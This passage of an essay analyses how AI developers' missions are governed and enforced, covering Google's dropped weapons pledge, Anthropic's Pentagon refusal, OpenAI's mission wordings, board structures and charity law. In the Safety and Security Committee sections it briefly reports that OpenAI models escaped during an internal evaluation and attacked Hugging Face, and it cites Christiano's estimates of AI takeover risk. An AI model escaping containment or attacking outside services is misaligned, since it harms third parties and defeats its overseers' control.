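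### Google's weapons pledge

Google once had a written limit of the same kind. In 2018 it was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Thousands of employees protested and some resigned, so Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out developing AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. DeepMind's founders had reportedly obtained a similar promise about military use when they sold their company to Google in 2014.

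Google removed the passage on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, citing "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to The Next Web. In an accompanying post, Hassabis and a colleague wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together. Google was using the argument from competition to justify ending a promise that had lasted almost seven years. Its position had also changed, because it had been bidding for military cloud contracts since the pledge.

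In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but this time the protest failed (Fortune, 2026). Google defended the agreement, saying it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner, *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026).

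Google kept some limit even without the pledge. After an internal ethics review, it withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. So a company with no legal commitment to a mission can also turn down military work it finds objectionable. But outsiders learned of this refusal through a leak, and they have no published rule to hold Google to next time.

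### If a rival will do the work anyway

Hours after the government punished Anthropic, OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. By May the Pentagon had deals with eight companies. Senator Warren's office lists them in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) and complains that the Pentagon has released no meaningful information about the limits in the deals. According to DW, the agreed purpose is "lawful operational use". An obvious objection to Anthropic's refusal is that it protected nobody and handed the work to companies with fewer scruples.

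Suppose that a rival will step in with probability *r*, and would do *k* times as much harm as the company that refuses. Counting only the direct effects, refusing reduces the expected harm if

*r* × *k* < 1

If the rival would do 25% more harm, refusing reduces expected harm only when the chance of being replaced is below 80%. The Pentagon had so many suppliers to choose from that this chance was close to 100%. Even if each of eight companies independently had a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all eight would refuse is about 6% (0.7⁸).

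Everything then depends on *k*, and the reply is weaker on this point than it looks. The department wanted Anthropic to drop its exclusions, so Claude would have been available for the same surveillance as any replacement. A careful company's participation improves matters only if the company can do the work more carefully. George could have done this at the weapons laboratory. The government's terms would not have let Anthropic do this in the two excluded areas, though by leaving it lost whatever good influence it had on the rest of the department's work.

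OpenAI says it obtained its own limits. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) permits "all lawful purposes" but rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. OpenAI runs its models in its own cloud with its own safeguards, and says this lets it check that the department keeps to these limits. It also asked the government to offer every laboratory the same terms and opposed the designation of Anthropic. If the limits hold, OpenAI is no worse a supplier to the department than Anthropic was.

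OpenAI's limits on how the Pentagon uses its models may not hold. Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* calls OpenAI's claim about surveillance misleading at best. The weapons clause bars the AI from directing weapons independently only where law or policy already requires human control, so OpenAI's control over how its models run does more to prevent such uses than the wording does. But if the limits fail, the Pentagon has roughly what it would have had if Anthropic had given in. Anthropic's refusal did little harm whether or not the limits hold.

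Anthropic's refusal may also have done some good. On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI added wording that bars the deliberate surveillance of Americans through "commercially acquired" personal information, the loophole Amodei had described on 26 February. OpenAI was facing public criticism by then, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to Anthropic. But anyone who argues that a refusal makes no difference has to assume that rivals' terms are fixed.

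Aid agencies have faced the same choice with more at stake. In late 1994 the French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the Rwandan refugee camps in Zaire and Tanzania because leaders of the genocide controlled the camps and were living off the aid. Other agencies stayed, arguing that refugees would die without them. Both positions were defensible. Those who left knew that others would continue the work, but they didn't want to be the ones supplying the killers. Kutz and Williams would recognise that reason, which doesn't depend on what anyone else did next.

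### Whether refusing revenue shows that a mission can bind

Anthropic's refusals are better evidence of its values than anything it has written about them, because a company that cared only about this year's revenue would not have made them. Besides giving up the Pentagon work, Amodei says, the company gave up several hundred million dollars by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

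A company that cared about its revenue over ten years might have done both. Refusing the Pentagon pleased staff who could easily work elsewhere, and CNBC reported that Claude topped Apple's free app chart within days. Anthropic's estimate of billions in lost business comes from a lawsuit, where it has a strong incentive to estimate high, and the loss didn't prevent a record share offering in November. The refusal may still have been sincere, since Amodei could not have known in February how it would turn out and the government was threatening serious damage.

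Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause took effect two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon. The company gave up the pledge because of what its competitors might do, but kept another limit while the government threatened to ruin part of its business. Pausing would have meant losing its place at the frontier, whereas the Pentagon's demand mainly put revenue and reputation at risk. The Gulf memo fits the same pattern. Amodei accepted money he disliked because he thought Anthropic could hardly stay at the frontier without it.

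Anthropic's values can therefore lead it to give up a good deal of money, whether or not those values come from its mission. But it has not yet kept a limit that it expected would make it lose its place among the leading developers.

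## Who decides what the mission requires

OpenAI has stated its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, Charter, tax filings and contracts, and in a set of principles that Altman published in 2026. The wordings differ enough to matter, so someone has to decide which one applies and what it requires in a particular case.

### OpenAI's versions of its mission

The certificate of incorporation is the nonprofit's founding legal document. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed with California's charity regulator, includes the original version from December 2015. That version gives the purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", says OpenAI will seek to open-source the technology "when applicable", and doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI amended the certificate in 2020 to include the Charter's sentence about ensuring that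 AGI benefits all of humanity.

The nonprofit also describes its mission to the American tax authority every year. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, compared the filings for 2016 to 2024 and found six different wordings. In 2018 OpenAI removed a statement that it wanted to share its plans openly. In 2021 it stopped offering to "help the world build safe AI technology" and said it would develop and deploy the technology itself. The word "safely", whose loss worried Ebrahim, first appeared in the filing for 2022 and lasted only two years. Every earlier filing had mentioned safe AI in some other way, so the loss of that word is less concerning than the absence of any reference to safety, which first occurred in the filing for 2024.

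OpenAI's mission is worded differently in two other documents. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), an agreement between OpenAI and investors, describes the mission as ensuring that "safe" AGI "is developed and benefits all of humanity". In their May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI's lawyers sometimes used the Charter's wording but elsewhere gave the mission as "to develop AGI that benefits all of humanity". Standing aside for a rival, as the stop-and-assist clause may one day require, could fulfil the Charter's version of the mission but not the lawyers' other wording.

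| Text | Purpose | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate of incorporation (2015, amended 2020) | At first to fund AI technology for the public, later to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity | Defines the nonprofit's mission in law |
| Charter (2018) | The same goal, with commitments on safety, shared benefits and cooperation | Principles for carrying out the mission |
| Tax filings (2016–2024) | Six wordings, the last identical to the Charter's mission sentence | A description that the tax authority can use to judge whether the nonprofit keeps to its purpose |
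| Investor agreement (2023) | To ensure that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity | A contract that put the mission and Charter ahead of profit |
| Altman's principles (2026) | The same goal, with five new principles | A company statement |

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which allowed OpenAI's recapitalization, defines the nonprofit's mission as the one in its certificate of incorporation and requires OpenAI Group's mission to be identical. The Group must also "publish" the Charter as the principles it will use to carry out the mission. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) treats this as a requirement to adopt the Charter, but concedes that the Charter would have to be in the Group's own certificate to bind it legally.

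### The 2026 principles

Altman's principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The Charter's headings were broadly distributed benefits, long-term safety, technical leadership and cooperative orientation. In both texts OpenAI opposes the concentration of power, but safety no longer has its own heading. Altman discusses it mainly under resilience, where he argues that society as a whole must prepare for dangers such as engineered pathogens and that OpenAI also needs to make its systems safe. Under empowerment, he says that the company will err on the side of caution when it is uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence comes in. He says that OpenAI's worries about releasing its language model GPT-2 in 2019 proved misplaced.

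The later text also sounds less binding. In the Charter, OpenAI says five times that it commits or is committed to something, and says its primary fiduciary duty is "to humanity". Altman writes "committed" once, in his closing sentence, and does not mention a fiduciary duty. Under adaptability, he expects OpenAI to change its positions as it learns more and imagines periods when it will have to trade some empowerment for more resilience.

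If the Charter and Altman's principles conflict, the directors should follow the Charter, because the agreement with California names it and predates Altman's principles by six months. But staff are likely to pay more attention to principles their chief executive wrote this year than to the Charter, which dates from 2018.

### Three ways to read a mission

The best argument for reading a mission by its plain words is that anyone can read them, including donors, employees and regulators, most of whom weren't present when the founders discussed what they wanted. Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which opposed OpenAI's first restructuring plan, takes this approach. It explains that Delaware's courts follow the plain meaning of a certificate of incorporation unless the wording is ambiguous, while California's are more willing to consider other evidence.

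OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity implies a concern for safety even without the word "safely", because an AGI that killed or subjugated people would not benefit them. This weakens Ebrahim's argument that it will be hard to hold OpenAI's boards accountable for safety when neither board's mission explicitly mentions it. But the wording doesn't settle how much risk is acceptable, or whether humanity gains more from a free chatbot with advertisements than from a slower research laboratory.

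People who read a mission by its founders' intentions can fill such gaps by asking what problem the founders wanted to solve. This is fair to donors, who gave money because of that problem. OpenAI's founders left a good deal of evidence, including Altman's 2017 remark that "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". But founders can disagree, change their minds and get the facts wrong. Weeks after the 2015 certificate promised open-source technology, Sutskever wrote to colleagues that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. OpenAI's lawyers say the founders also expected donations to cover the cost.

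The lawyers treat the mission as a fixed purpose whose application changes, and describe the company's history as "continuous evolution in furtherance of its mission". A school founded in 1900 to teach poor children to read can buy computers without betraying its founder. Similarly, publishing all research may have been the best way to benefit humanity in 2015, but would be reckless once models can help people make weapons. However, this reading lets a company describe any profitable change as evolution, so the company should have to say which new fact justifies the change. In May 2023 Altman told Congress that certain safeguards kept the company focused on its mission. The signatories of the open letter urged the two attorneys general to demand an explanation of what had happened by September 2024 to turn the same safeguards into obstacles.

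The readings lead to different conclusions about one of those safeguards, the nonprofit's right to govern AGI. Altman had testified that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern". Since the recapitalization, the nonprofit has had no special right to govern AGI, although it appoints the Group's directors and can block decisions on safety grounds. On the plain-words reading, losing that right is acceptable as long as AGI still benefits everyone. The loss is hard to reconcile with the founders' intentions, since Altman originally proposed to Musk that the technology belong to the world through a nonprofit. On the evolving reading, OpenAI has to explain what changed. Its main explanation is that it needed capital, which is a better reason for selling shares than for giving up the right to govern AGI.

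Letting a company's interpretation of its mission evolve suits a technology that changes quickly, but only if someone other than the company's executives judges its explanations for the changes. At OpenAI, the directors are responsible for this.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

Under its original bylaws, the nonprofit had no members except its directors. They elected one another, could remove one another with or without cause, and could amend the bylaws. No investor or employee had a vote. On paper, few company boards have had more freedom to interpret a mission and act on it.

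On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors used that power to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman, the chair, from the board, and he resigned from the company the same day. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal only minutes before the public did.

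Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to reverse their decision, and some investors considered suing. Employees stood to lose a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Late on Sunday the directors appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

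OpenAI announced late on Tuesday that Altman would return as chief executive. D'Angelo kept his board seat, and the other three directors who had voted against Altman left. Bret Taylor and the former Treasury Secretary Larry Summers joined the board. Altman rejoined it in March 2024, after the law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

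Toner disputed the idea that safety had nothing to do with it. On a podcast in May 2024, she said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Taylor cited the review's conclusions in response.

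More details have come from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, which went to trial in 2026. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. He also testified that during the crisis the directors discussed a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of OpenAI. He recalled that when executives warned that the company might collapse without Altman, Toner replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission.

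Toner's reported answer is defensible on the plain wording of the mission, since OpenAI can fulfil it through others' work. But OpenAI's collapse would have served the mission only if its staff and technology had ended up somewhere safer. They would most likely have gone to Microsoft, and although the directors had the authority to destroy the company's value, they had no control over what happened next.

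Court records from the trial also show that Altman had stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the recapitalization. It calls this part of a pattern of self-dealing. The stakes make it more important that directors get full information from him, though they do not prove that he hid anything or improperly influenced a contract.

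OpenAI's lawyers say the nonprofit "emerged stronger than ever" from the crisis, with a larger board and better rules. They call it outrageous to suggest that employees supported Altman for the sake of their shares. Many employees probably did believe he was the best leader for the mission, but their shares gave them a reason to believe it. The two motives are hard to separate, even for the employees themselves.

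The episode does not settle whether directors can overrule staff and investors. The directors never explained publicly what Altman had misled them about, so employees had little reason to side with them. A board that published a clear case about safety might keep more of its staff. It would also face more pressure, because OpenAI now has thousands of employees and investors have far more to lose.

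### The overlapping boards

The OpenAI Foundation has 11 directors, nine of whom also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation is supposed to supervise. The other two are Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. A simple majority of the Foundation's board is six, so replacing the Group's directors by such a vote would require support from at least four of those same directors.

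Directors who sit on both boards have different duties on each. On the Foundation's board, they serve the mission and its public beneficiaries. On the Group's board, they must balance the mission against shareholders' interests, except on matters of safety and security. Not for Private Gain questions whether even conscientious people could always keep track of which role they are in. The agreement with California Attorney General Rob Bonta requires them to take annual training on the subject, which the Group's own compliance officer and outside lawyers provide.

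Overlap helps because a director who sits on both boards knows what the company is doing. The directors in 2023 would have supervised the company better if they had heard about ChatGPT before its release. But the Foundation can get the same information with less overlap. Kolter can attend every meeting of the Group's board and receives its papers without being a member.

A majority of the Group's directors must also be independent of the company. The Group's board decides who qualifies, and OpenAI has counted D'Angelo as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that about two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, in which D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman all held shares. D'Angelo may have taken no part in the decision, but he might not count as independent under a stricter standard.

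Shareholders also have some power over the Group's board. They can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation voted its 26% of the shares against a removal, about 90% of the other shares would have to be in favour. This threshold falls as the Foundation's stake shrinks. A director who delayed a profitable product for the sake of the mission would know that removal was difficult but possible.

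### The Safety and Security Committee

The Foundation has its most direct power over the business through its Safety and Security Committee, which can block a model's release. The committee's members must consider only the mission, so they decide what it requires on questions of safety.

Outsiders know little about how the committee does this. Not for Private Gain noted in November 2025 that the September 2024 document setting out the committee's powers was not public. The group argued that part-time directors could not oversee a company of thousands without full-time staff and outside experts. It also saw a conflict of interest in the Foundation's warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises steeply within 15 years. Committee members who wanted the Foundation to have more money for good causes would have a reason to favour speed.

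The attack on Hugging Face was the committee's first big public test. The models escaped during an internal evaluation, which falls within the committee's remit because it covers safety during development as well as finished products. In September, Сизов (2026) reported for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and that OpenAI had not answered a request for his view. The committee may have acted forcefully in private, but the public cannot tell whether it did, or whether its members interpret the mission differently from the executives.

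### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced on 9 September 2026 that Christiano was joining its board and the committee, and would attend the Group's board meetings as a non-voting observer. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center and advised the American government. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and said people willing to challenge prevailing assumptions made its governance stronger.

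Critics were less impressed by Christiano's appointment. *OpenAI Report Card* calls it the bare minimum and suggests it was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. It points out that he arrived about six weeks before the deadline in the agreement with California, which gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who did not sit on the Group's board. Two months before his appointment, OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards.

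In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said that joining the board was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

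By November he was more worried. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year nearer to 10% than 1%, and higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said developers should stop improving their training algorithms "right now", because thieves could steal them. He expected better security to take at least months, possibly six to twelve. He was speaking as a private citizen, and admitted that few people shared his view.

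Christiano would be an odd choice if OpenAI wanted publicity, because he has publicly called for it to stop a central part of its work. His candour is good evidence that he is independent, but little evidence that his colleagues will follow him. He has one vote on the Foundation's board and none on the Group's. Whether the committee can pause research on algorithms depends on how its powers are interpreted, but a committee that took its duty to the mission seriously would at least have to answer his argument.

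### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elect some of its directors. When Anthropic described the trust in September 2023, there were five trustees, with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and charity. The trustees choose their own successors. They hold a special class of shares that carries no right to profits but lets them elect one of five directors at first and eventually a majority. Christiano was one of the original trustees and left in 2024 to work for the government.

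The Trust was slow to use this power. It appointed Jay Kreps, head of a data company, in 2024, and Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. When Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board in April 2026, Anthropic said that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority. Critics had complained that Hastings had no visible record of concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Compared with researchers, people who have run large companies may be better at questioning executives, but they may also be more receptive to commercial arguments.

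The trustees cannot directly dismiss the chief executive or stop a release. They have to rely on directors, who owe duties to shareholders as well as to the public benefit. Under the terms Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case the experiment failed, but it also makes the trustees' independence depend on shareholders' tolerance, which is harder to count on in a listed company than among a few early investors who chose Anthropic for its principles.

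The trustees have fewer conflicts of interest than OpenAI's Foundation because they own nothing that gains value when development is rushed. But they are further from decisions, since they don't sit on the board they appoint and, unlike Kolter's committee, can't halt a release. Anthropic's policy required the company to consult them before amending its pledge to pause, and it then withdrew the pledge. The public doesn't know whether the trustees agreed or were overruled, so the Trust is as hard to assess as OpenAI's committee.

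### How humanity can be heard

All these interpreters act on behalf of people who did not choose them. In discussing democratization, Altman writes that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and egalitarian principles and not be "just made by AI labs". He also uses the word to mean giving everyone access to AI, which is different. People with ChatGPT accounts can decide how to use it, but neither they nor people who have never used it have a say in how fast OpenAI trains the next model.

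The companies have consulted the public on smaller questions. In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for an experimental version of Claude in 2023. These exercises show that ordinary people can give useful answers to hard questions. But the companies chose the questions, and they did not ask whether to build AGI, race a rival or withdraw a promise.

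OpenAI also set up a commission in 2025 to advise its nonprofit. Its members included Dolores Huerta, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union, and Robert Ross, a former head of a Californian health foundation. OpenAI's lawyers told the attorney general that the commission had asked a broad range of community organisations for ideas, including the petitioners who opposed the company's plans. But the commission's job was to guide the nonprofit's charitable work in areas such as health and education, and it had no say in how OpenAI made money or what risks the company took.

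There are good reasons not to put every decision to a vote. Most people have no time to study model evaluations, publishing some of the evidence would help attackers, and a global referendum is impossible. A company could still publish its reasons before a major decision and answer objections, as government agencies often do with new regulations. A randomly chosen panel of citizens could hear confidential evidence, as juries do. OpenAI has to report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, but reporting what it has done gives the public no part in deciding it.

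Elected officials come closest to representing humanity in OpenAI's present structure. Directors must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and Delaware's attorney general has a similar arrangement. Those two states have about 40 million people, or 0.5% of the world's population. Anyone else can write to these officials. The American consumer group Public Citizen (2024) did so seven weeks after Altman's return, urging California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit.

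## How courts and attorneys general can enforce a mission

American charity law also separates purposes from means, and it protects purposes much more strongly. Courts seldom let a charity change its purpose. They more readily let it change a donor's terms about how to pursue that purpose, and they leave most other choices of means to the directors. OpenAI is subject to this law because a charity controls it, whereas no charity controls Anthropic or Google.

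### Changing a charity's purpose

Francis Jackson, a Boston abolitionist who died in 1861, left $10,000 to turn public opinion against slavery. Slavery was abolished before the courts had settled his will, so in 1867 the highest court of Massachusetts redirected the money to educating freed slaves. It relied on a doctrine called cy pres, from the old French for "as near as possible". A court may use cy pres only when the original purpose has become impossible, unlawful, impracticable or, in some states, wasteful, and the new purpose must be close to the old one.

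Courts won't let a charity depart from its stated purpose just because its money would do more good elsewhere. Beryl Buck, who died in 1975, left oil shares worth about $10 million to help the needy and support other good causes in Marin County, a wealthy area north of San Francisco. A takeover then raised the shares' value more than twentyfold, and the foundation managing the money asked to spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. A California judge refused in 1986 because the foundation could still spend the money in Marin.

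OpenAI's purpose would be just as hard to change this way. Ensuring that AGI benefits humanity is neither impossible nor unlawful. That purpose would stay lawful even if Congress banned building AGI, since a ban might be the best way to achieve it.

California's courts also hold directors to the purposes for which a charity raised its money. In 1977 an appeals court considered a Los Angeles charity that had leased out its hospital and meant to spend the rent on clinics for the poor. The judges accepted that clinics were a worthy cause, but ruled that the charity had to spend its money on running a hospital because it had presented itself to the public as one.

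### Changing the means

Albert Barnes left a collection of paintings for teaching, on condition that they stay where he had hung them in a suburb of Philadelphia. By 2004 his foundation was running out of money and asked a court to let it move them into the city. The judge allowed the move only after hearing evidence that less drastic steps, such as selling other property, would not save the foundation.

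Under the doctrine of equitable deviation, a court can change a term about means when circumstances the donor did not foresee have made that term an obstacle to the purpose. A judge, who has no stake in the answer, tests whether the change is necessary by asking whether less drastic steps would be enough.

A charity needs this permission only where a donor or a founding document has specified how it must pursue its purpose. Otherwise the directors decide, and courts defer to them if they inform themselves, act in good faith and have nothing personal to gain. Even when directors fail in their duties, judges can be lenient. In 1974 a federal judge in Washington found that a hospital's trustees had left much of its money earning little or no interest, some of it at banks they helped to run. He ordered them to disclose such connections and supervise the money properly, but awarded no damages.

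OpenAI's promise to benefit everyone is so broad that it gives people fewer grounds to sue its directors, though more grounds for moral complaint. The Los Angeles charity's purpose was to run a hospital, so it could not give up the hospital without giving up its purpose. OpenAI's purpose is an outcome, and issuing shares, running advertisements and racing Google are all means to it. A judge would ask whether the directors chose these means honestly, but rarely whether they chose well.

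Self-dealing is the main exception. Directors may not use a charity's property to enrich themselves, whatever the charity's purpose, and judges examine a decision much more closely when a director stood to gain from it.

### Who may sue a charity

The beneficiaries of most charities are too numerous and too vaguely defined to sue, so a public official sues for them. In Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charities that hold assets or do business there, including those from other states.

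A charity's own directors can also sue. In California, so can a person with a contractual or property interest in its assets, or anyone the attorney general authorises. Ordinary donors and members of the public can only ask the attorney general to act. This restriction protects charities from frivolous lawsuits and lawsuits by rivals. It also leaves the decision to act with an elected official who has many other duties and may not want to fight one of the state's biggest employers.

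### The weaker duty of a public benefit corporation

No official has the equivalent job for public benefit corporations. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter governs both Anthropic and OpenAI Group, and Section 365 requires directors to balance interests.

Under the same section, directors owe no duty to anyone on account of that person's interest in the public benefit, even though they are supposed to weigh such interests. They satisfy their duties to the company and its shareholders if a decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Unless the company's certificate of incorporation says otherwise, a director who fails to balance the required interests but has no conflict of interest has not acted disloyally or in bad faith. Many Delaware companies exempt their directors from paying damages except for disloyalty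 or bad faith, so a successful plaintiff could hope mainly for a court order.

Section 367 restricts who can sue. Plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. OpenAI is unlisted, and 2% of it is worth $25 billion at its latest fundraising valuation of $1.25 trillion. The Foundation and Microsoft each own far more than that, but few other investors could sue without joining others. Anthropic began trading at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company* (2026). Its listing reduced the stake plaintiffs need from about $30 billion to $2 million.

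Going public has therefore made Anthropic's duty much easier to enforce, though enforcement would not necessarily benefit humanity. Directors must also weigh shareholders' financial interests, so an investor who thought Anthropic was spending too much time on safety could sue under the same section as one who thought it was spending too little. Directors who had informed themselves and had no conflict of interest would probably defeat either suit.

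The main effect of the law is to protect directors who want to put the mission first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to own it, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which quotes him, explains that a PBC's directors could have considered more than the price. Section 365 would not have required them to turn Musk down.

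The reporting rules are also lenient. Under Section 366, a PBC must tell its stockholders at least every two years how well it has promoted its public benefit, but the board chooses the objectives and the measures of success. The company need not publish the report unless its certificate or bylaws require it. Section 363 does help OpenAI's mission. It bars a nonprofit corporation without shares from merging with a PBC, so the Foundation cannot merge into the business it controls.

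Anthropic's founders have more practical power over its mission than any plaintiff is likely to get. Mowshowitz concludes from the company's share filing that a special Class F share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, and that they and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Google DeepMind's mission has no more legal force than "Don't be evil", the motto in Google's 2004 share prospectus.

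### The conditions of October 2025

When OpenAI wanted to recapitalize, the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their power over charities to demand conditions. Kathy Jennings of Delaware had opened her review a year earlier, in October 2024, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Neither she nor Rob Bonta of California formally approved it, but each agreed not to object. Bonta agreed on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts, so he could still object if it had.

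Both states required OpenAI Group to have the same mission as the nonprofit, so the business cannot adopt a more convenient one, and it needs the Foundation's written consent to amend its mission. But the Group does not have to give the mission the same weight, because on most questions its directors only have to balance it against other interests. In a press release, Jennings's office describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". This partly answers Ebrahim's worry about the missing word "safely", because Jennings represents humanity in Delaware and reads safety into the mission anyway, though the press release would not bind a court.

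California's agreement calls for the Group to "publish" the OpenAI Charter, while the Delaware Department of Justice says OpenAI committed to using the Charter's principles. If OpenAI published the Charter but ignored it, a state could argue that OpenAI had broken its commitment, and OpenAI could reply that it had promised California only to publish it. Neither state required anyone to check whether the stop-and-assist clause applies.

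The most demanding condition requires the Group's directors to consider only the mission, and not shareholders' profits, when they decide safety and security issues. On these issues, a business whose investors own most of the shares must act like a charity. However, the agreement does not define safety and security issues, and the directors themselves will usually decide whether the condition applies.

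The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a release, even for a model that passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security. The committee has no stated duty to use these powers, and the agreement does not expressly mention halting training or an internal test. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, so blocking a release would not have prevented the attack. Whether the committee could prevent a similar one may depend on how broadly it reads its right of approval.

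Finally, the Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to any of four changes:

- a change of control of the Group
- a change to the Group's mission
- the loss of the Foundation's sole right to appoint the Group's directors, or any other material cut to the rights of its special shares
- a move of either headquarters out of California

A notice that omits material facts does not count, and California can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Attorney General Bonta cannot veto a change he dislikes, but he would have three weeks to persuade OpenAI to drop it or a judge to stop it. The list of changes that require notice omits rewriting the Charter and issuing new shares that dilute the Foundation's stake without changing control. Delaware is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance, but its announcement doesn't specify the number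 of days.

All these arrangements depend on the Foundation keeping its special shares. The Foundation's board decides whether to give them up, and most of its members also sit on the Group's board.

The California Attorney General can take a dispute about the agreement to the San Francisco Superior Court. The only parties are the state and the nonprofit, which made promises on the Group's behalf, so an employee or user who sees a breach has no right to sue under it. California also bargained partly for itself. OpenAI's first promise is to keep both headquarters in the state, and the preamble credits the company with thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year of economic benefit. The location of OpenAI's offices matters little to humanity, although keeping the company in California also keeps it within reach of the state's attorney general.

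### Commercial decisions outside the safety rule

The largest gap in both states' conditions is business strategy. Advertising, prices, share sales and contracts for computing power are not obviously safety issues, so the Group's directors can weigh shareholders' interests when deciding on them. Yet these decisions determine how much pressure the company will be under when safety questions come up. For example, a director is allowed to consider investors' returns when she signs a $20 billion contract for chips. If a model fails a safety test a year later, when the company needs revenue to pay for those chips, she must disregard investors' returns in deciding what to do. Even a conscientious director would find that hard, and an outsider could not tell whether she had done it.

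The attorneys general could have closed the gap by treating the pace of development as a safety issue. OpenAI would then have had to disregard shareholders' interests in most of its strategy, and it is doubtful that investors would have bought ordinary shares on those terms. A narrow reading of safety, limited to the dangers of a particular model, leaves out most of what critics of the AGI race object to.

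Paul Christiano's call for developers to stop improving their training algorithms would be a good test. His reason was that thieves could steal the algorithms, so his proposal raises a security issue on any natural reading. If the Group's board considers it, the directors must ignore what a pause would cost shareholders. They could still reject it for reasons related to the mission, such as the risk that a less careful rival would pull ahead.

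### Musk v. Altman

Musk's suit came closer than any other to getting a court to rule on whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose by turning to commerce. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, sued in California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case in June, and sued again in federal court that August.

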